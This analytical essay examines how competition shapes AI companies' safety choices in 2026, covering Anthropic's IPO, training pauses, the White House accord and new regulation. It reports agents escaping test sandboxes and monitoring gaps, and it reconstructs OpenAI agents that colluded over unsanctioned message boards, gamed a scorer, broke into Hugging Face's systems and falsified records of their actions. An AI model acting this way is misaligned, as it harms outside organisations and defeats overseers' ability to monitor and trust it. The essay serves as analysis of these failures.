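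Anthropic could survive such a delay, though. Most of its $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of the year came from a rise in the value of bonds convertible into shares, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). The operating loss was $693 million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion on hand and reads the prospectus as claiming that the business will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. The pressure on Anthropic therefore comes less from the risk of running out of money than from the risk of falling behind.

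Company law does not oblige Anthropic to take every profit either. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' profits against its stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the directors, while the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. This structure gives the company room to refuse deals on safety grounds, as NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* points out, but the people in charge still have to choose to refuse them.

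### Tests that reached real organisations

The evidence for ignorance is stronger than the evidence for greed, because the companies supplied much of it themselves. In July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). The company told Congress in a letter that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did. It later walked the letter back, according to a list of criticisms reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A misconfiguration can explain how a model reached a real system, but not what the model did there.

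OpenAI took some time to discover what its own agents had done. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had also reached four other services. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

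Some of this ignorance came from incomplete monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not monitored every training run and test in which models could use tools, and had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. The wider monitoring it then introduced uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. A company can therefore save money every day by monitoring less, and it suffers for this only if something goes wrong.

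Further security reviews have not removed the problem. During OpenAI's review in September, agents that it had told to attack its defences escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and reported that it had found no easy way for agents to escape without its monitors noticing. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other flaws, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their tests.

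The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus also warns that a model's new abilities may go undiscovered until after its release. This is weaker evidence than the incidents, because companies have a legal reason to list every possible risk in a prospectus. But the warning makes it hard for Anthropic to claim later that nobody could have foreseen this happening.

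### What the companies gave up

Caution sometimes prevailed over profit, and both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they repaired the flaws. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI said the security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

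On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

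Shelving a model is expensive, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold GPT-6.1 back, like the airlines in Boudry's example, because customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions in their own systems. The pauses also followed incidents that had publicly embarrassed the companies.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, is a better test, because much of the danger fell on people who were not its customers. Anthropic limited the release and told investors that this might have cost it revenue. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He has also described strictly filtering biological information and refusing to sell to companies based in China as costly choices. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic,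 accepts that Amodei's examples came at substantial cost, though he thinks other considerations compelled the company to act in several of them.

### Whether restraint held

The table sets the main pauses of the year beside what else was happening in the market.

| When in 2026 | What a company held back | What happened meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic delayed the release of Mythos | Anthropic lost much of its lead, by Amodei's account |
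| August | OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks | OpenAI continued its work on products for customers |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
| Late September to 17 November | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and prepared a successor | Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November |
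| November, until at least January 2027 | Anthropic delayed training its next base model | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

No company responded to a rival's pause by pausing too. Still, the companies held back for a while, which suggests that competition left them some room. OpenAI's two pauses in training lasted 25 days in total, about 7% of a year, and neither stopped everything. A leading company seems able to lose weeks despite the competition, and perhaps a few months in the case of Mythos. None of these episodes shows what a company would do if safety required it to wait two years.

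The pauses changed how OpenAI trained its models more than what it was trying to build. It cut off internet access before resuming training, and it extended its monitoring. But GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than two months after the company shelved its predecessor, and two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI rated the model "critical" for cybersecurity risk. It was also the company's first public model with a "high" rating for the ability to speed up the development of new AI.

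Some people inside the companies wanted a more general slowdown. Employees published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July, and Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026), Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Employees have a say in these decisions partly because the companies still need them, but that may change as AI leads more of the research.

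Amodei's essay is more consistent with a reluctant competitor than with one indifferent to the danger. An indifferent company would gain little by asking Congress to slow down the whole industry, though it might gain something, because rules that bind everyone protect whoever is already ahead. In October Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would do nothing on its own except let in the evaluators. That was slightly too harsh, since the same prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month in training a new base model.

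Amodei announced that delay more prominently on 30 November, in the second part of his essay. Anthropic would begin training in January instead of November and improve its security and alignment work in the meantime. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help make future models more capable. If it finished a frontier model every three months, it would be unable to use its newest one this way about 15% of the time. During each wait, it could still use older models for this purpose and the newest one for safety work.

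Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins. The company also decides for itself which research counts as safety work. The blog believes Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But if rivals cannot check the delay either, the delay gives them little reason to slow down in return. Davidson's argument that a few leaders could learn to cooperate depends on the same kind of checking.

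### The accord and the new rules

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor who published his findings could tell each company whether the others had really paused. But the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that breaks it risks little beyond its reputation. Anthropic said afterwards that "you can't do safety from second place", according to the list that Mowshowitz reproduces. If every signatory believes this, the accord has not relieved the pressure to come first.

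Binding rules in California, New York and the European Union require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

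A duty to publish applies to every competitor, so nobody loses business by obeying it. Published frameworks and records also make harm easier to prove, which would have helped against Critch and Russell's X-corp. But finishing first is still an advantage, and each developer writes its own framework. Critics complain that Anthropic's legal compliance framework contains nothing binding about models the company uses internally. That would be a serious gap, since the break-ins of 2026 came from tests, not from products sold to customers.

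Amodei has asked Congress for something stronger, a wait of 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer. Such a rule would change the incentives directly, because American rivals would lose the same amount of time, though developers abroad would not. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models, including Chinese ones, trail the best closed models by only about four months. That wait equals half to three quarters of the lead.

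That comparison makes slowing down look reckless to anyone who thinks the United States is in a race with China. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American rush could provoke the race it is meant to win. They want the United States to improve safety on its own as well as through cooperation. The Trump administration has instead promised to remove regulatory barriers. Anthropic's draft of a federal law, which leaked in the autumn, would have replaced much state law, and Mowshowitz did not think it was clearly better than passing no federal law.

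### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious incident of the year is also the hardest to classify. On 8 July OpenAI started running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can find and use flaws in software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, but had mistakenly given some of them impossible tasks. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research reconstructed what happened next.

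About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. They then wrongly expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got those answers and fail them for cheating. Agents looked for information about the scorer at Hugging Face, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face's systems. The investigators judged that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal solutions.

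Several features resemble drift. The score was a proxy for hacking skill, and the agents pursued the score, much as the police force in Christiano's example reduces complaints instead of burglaries. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the result. The harm also depended on many agents acting together, since even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done the same things alone. A tester who had examined a single agent might have missed this, as the developers did in Critch and Russell's example of a stress chatbot.

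But these events took less than a week, no firm replaced its staff, and no voter lost influence. Another difference is that the machines in the Hammer Co. story do what their owner asks. According to Wijk and colleagues, these agents knew that the attack was unethical and outside the task, yet more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined it.

That knowledge points towards the deliberate pathway. So does the fact that the agents sought access to other systems because it would help them reach their goal. They assigned work to one another, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. They also experimented with falsifying records of their actions. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained false entries, all of them small.

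However, the agents showed little interest in power beyond the test. Greenblatt (2026) reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were trying to fool a scoring program, and often wrote their plans openly in their reasoning. The agents' activity at Hugging Face dropped once it had produced little that helped with the scorer. An agent that valued access for its own sake would have had a reason to continue. The drop is weak evidence about their aims, though, because many of the agents had also reached the end of their runs by then.

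The agents acted strategically against human limits, which rules out pure drift, but they did not try to keep control over people, which the deliberate pathway requires. One explanation is that their task was short. After the test, further access would have been useless to an agent that cared only about its score. An agent with the same disposition and a year-long task might have more to gain from keeping its access and avoiding interruption, but this incident does not show whether it would try to do so.

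The case also weakens the reassurance that Thorstad took from GPT-4o's moral objections to a harmful plan. At Hugging Face, most of the agents recognised a moral objection but went ahead anyway to get a passing score. At least one refused to take part and called the activity malicious, in a passage that a reader quotes in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*.

Critch and Russell classify harms by what the makers intended, and the break-in would count as "worse than expected" if OpenAI did not know the danger. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. If managers knew this at the time and carried on because stopping was expensive, the case would be closer to willful indifference. The investigation did not cover whether this happened.

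There are other reasons to treat the findings with caution. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could remove non-public information from their account. They took no payment, and they say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They inferred the agents' motives mainly from written reasoning, which may not reveal what in the agents' training caused the behaviour. To find the cause, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

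One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning that might be the last. Christiano had worried in 2019 that quickly fixing small failures could end such warnings. OpenAI's fixes could have that effect if they taught models to avoid detection, but they could also make the models safer, and the absence of another incident would not show which had happened.

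A model that OpenAI used internally was responsible for most of the attack, and the investigators call it "highly persistent". Customers would pay for persistence, because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle is little use on a long task. But a persistent agent that cannot complete a task honestly may keep going until it finds a dishonest way. Competition could therefore encourage a trait that leads to strategic rule-breaking. OpenAI showed by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra that a company can also select against such behaviour, at least when it has recently seen the damage.
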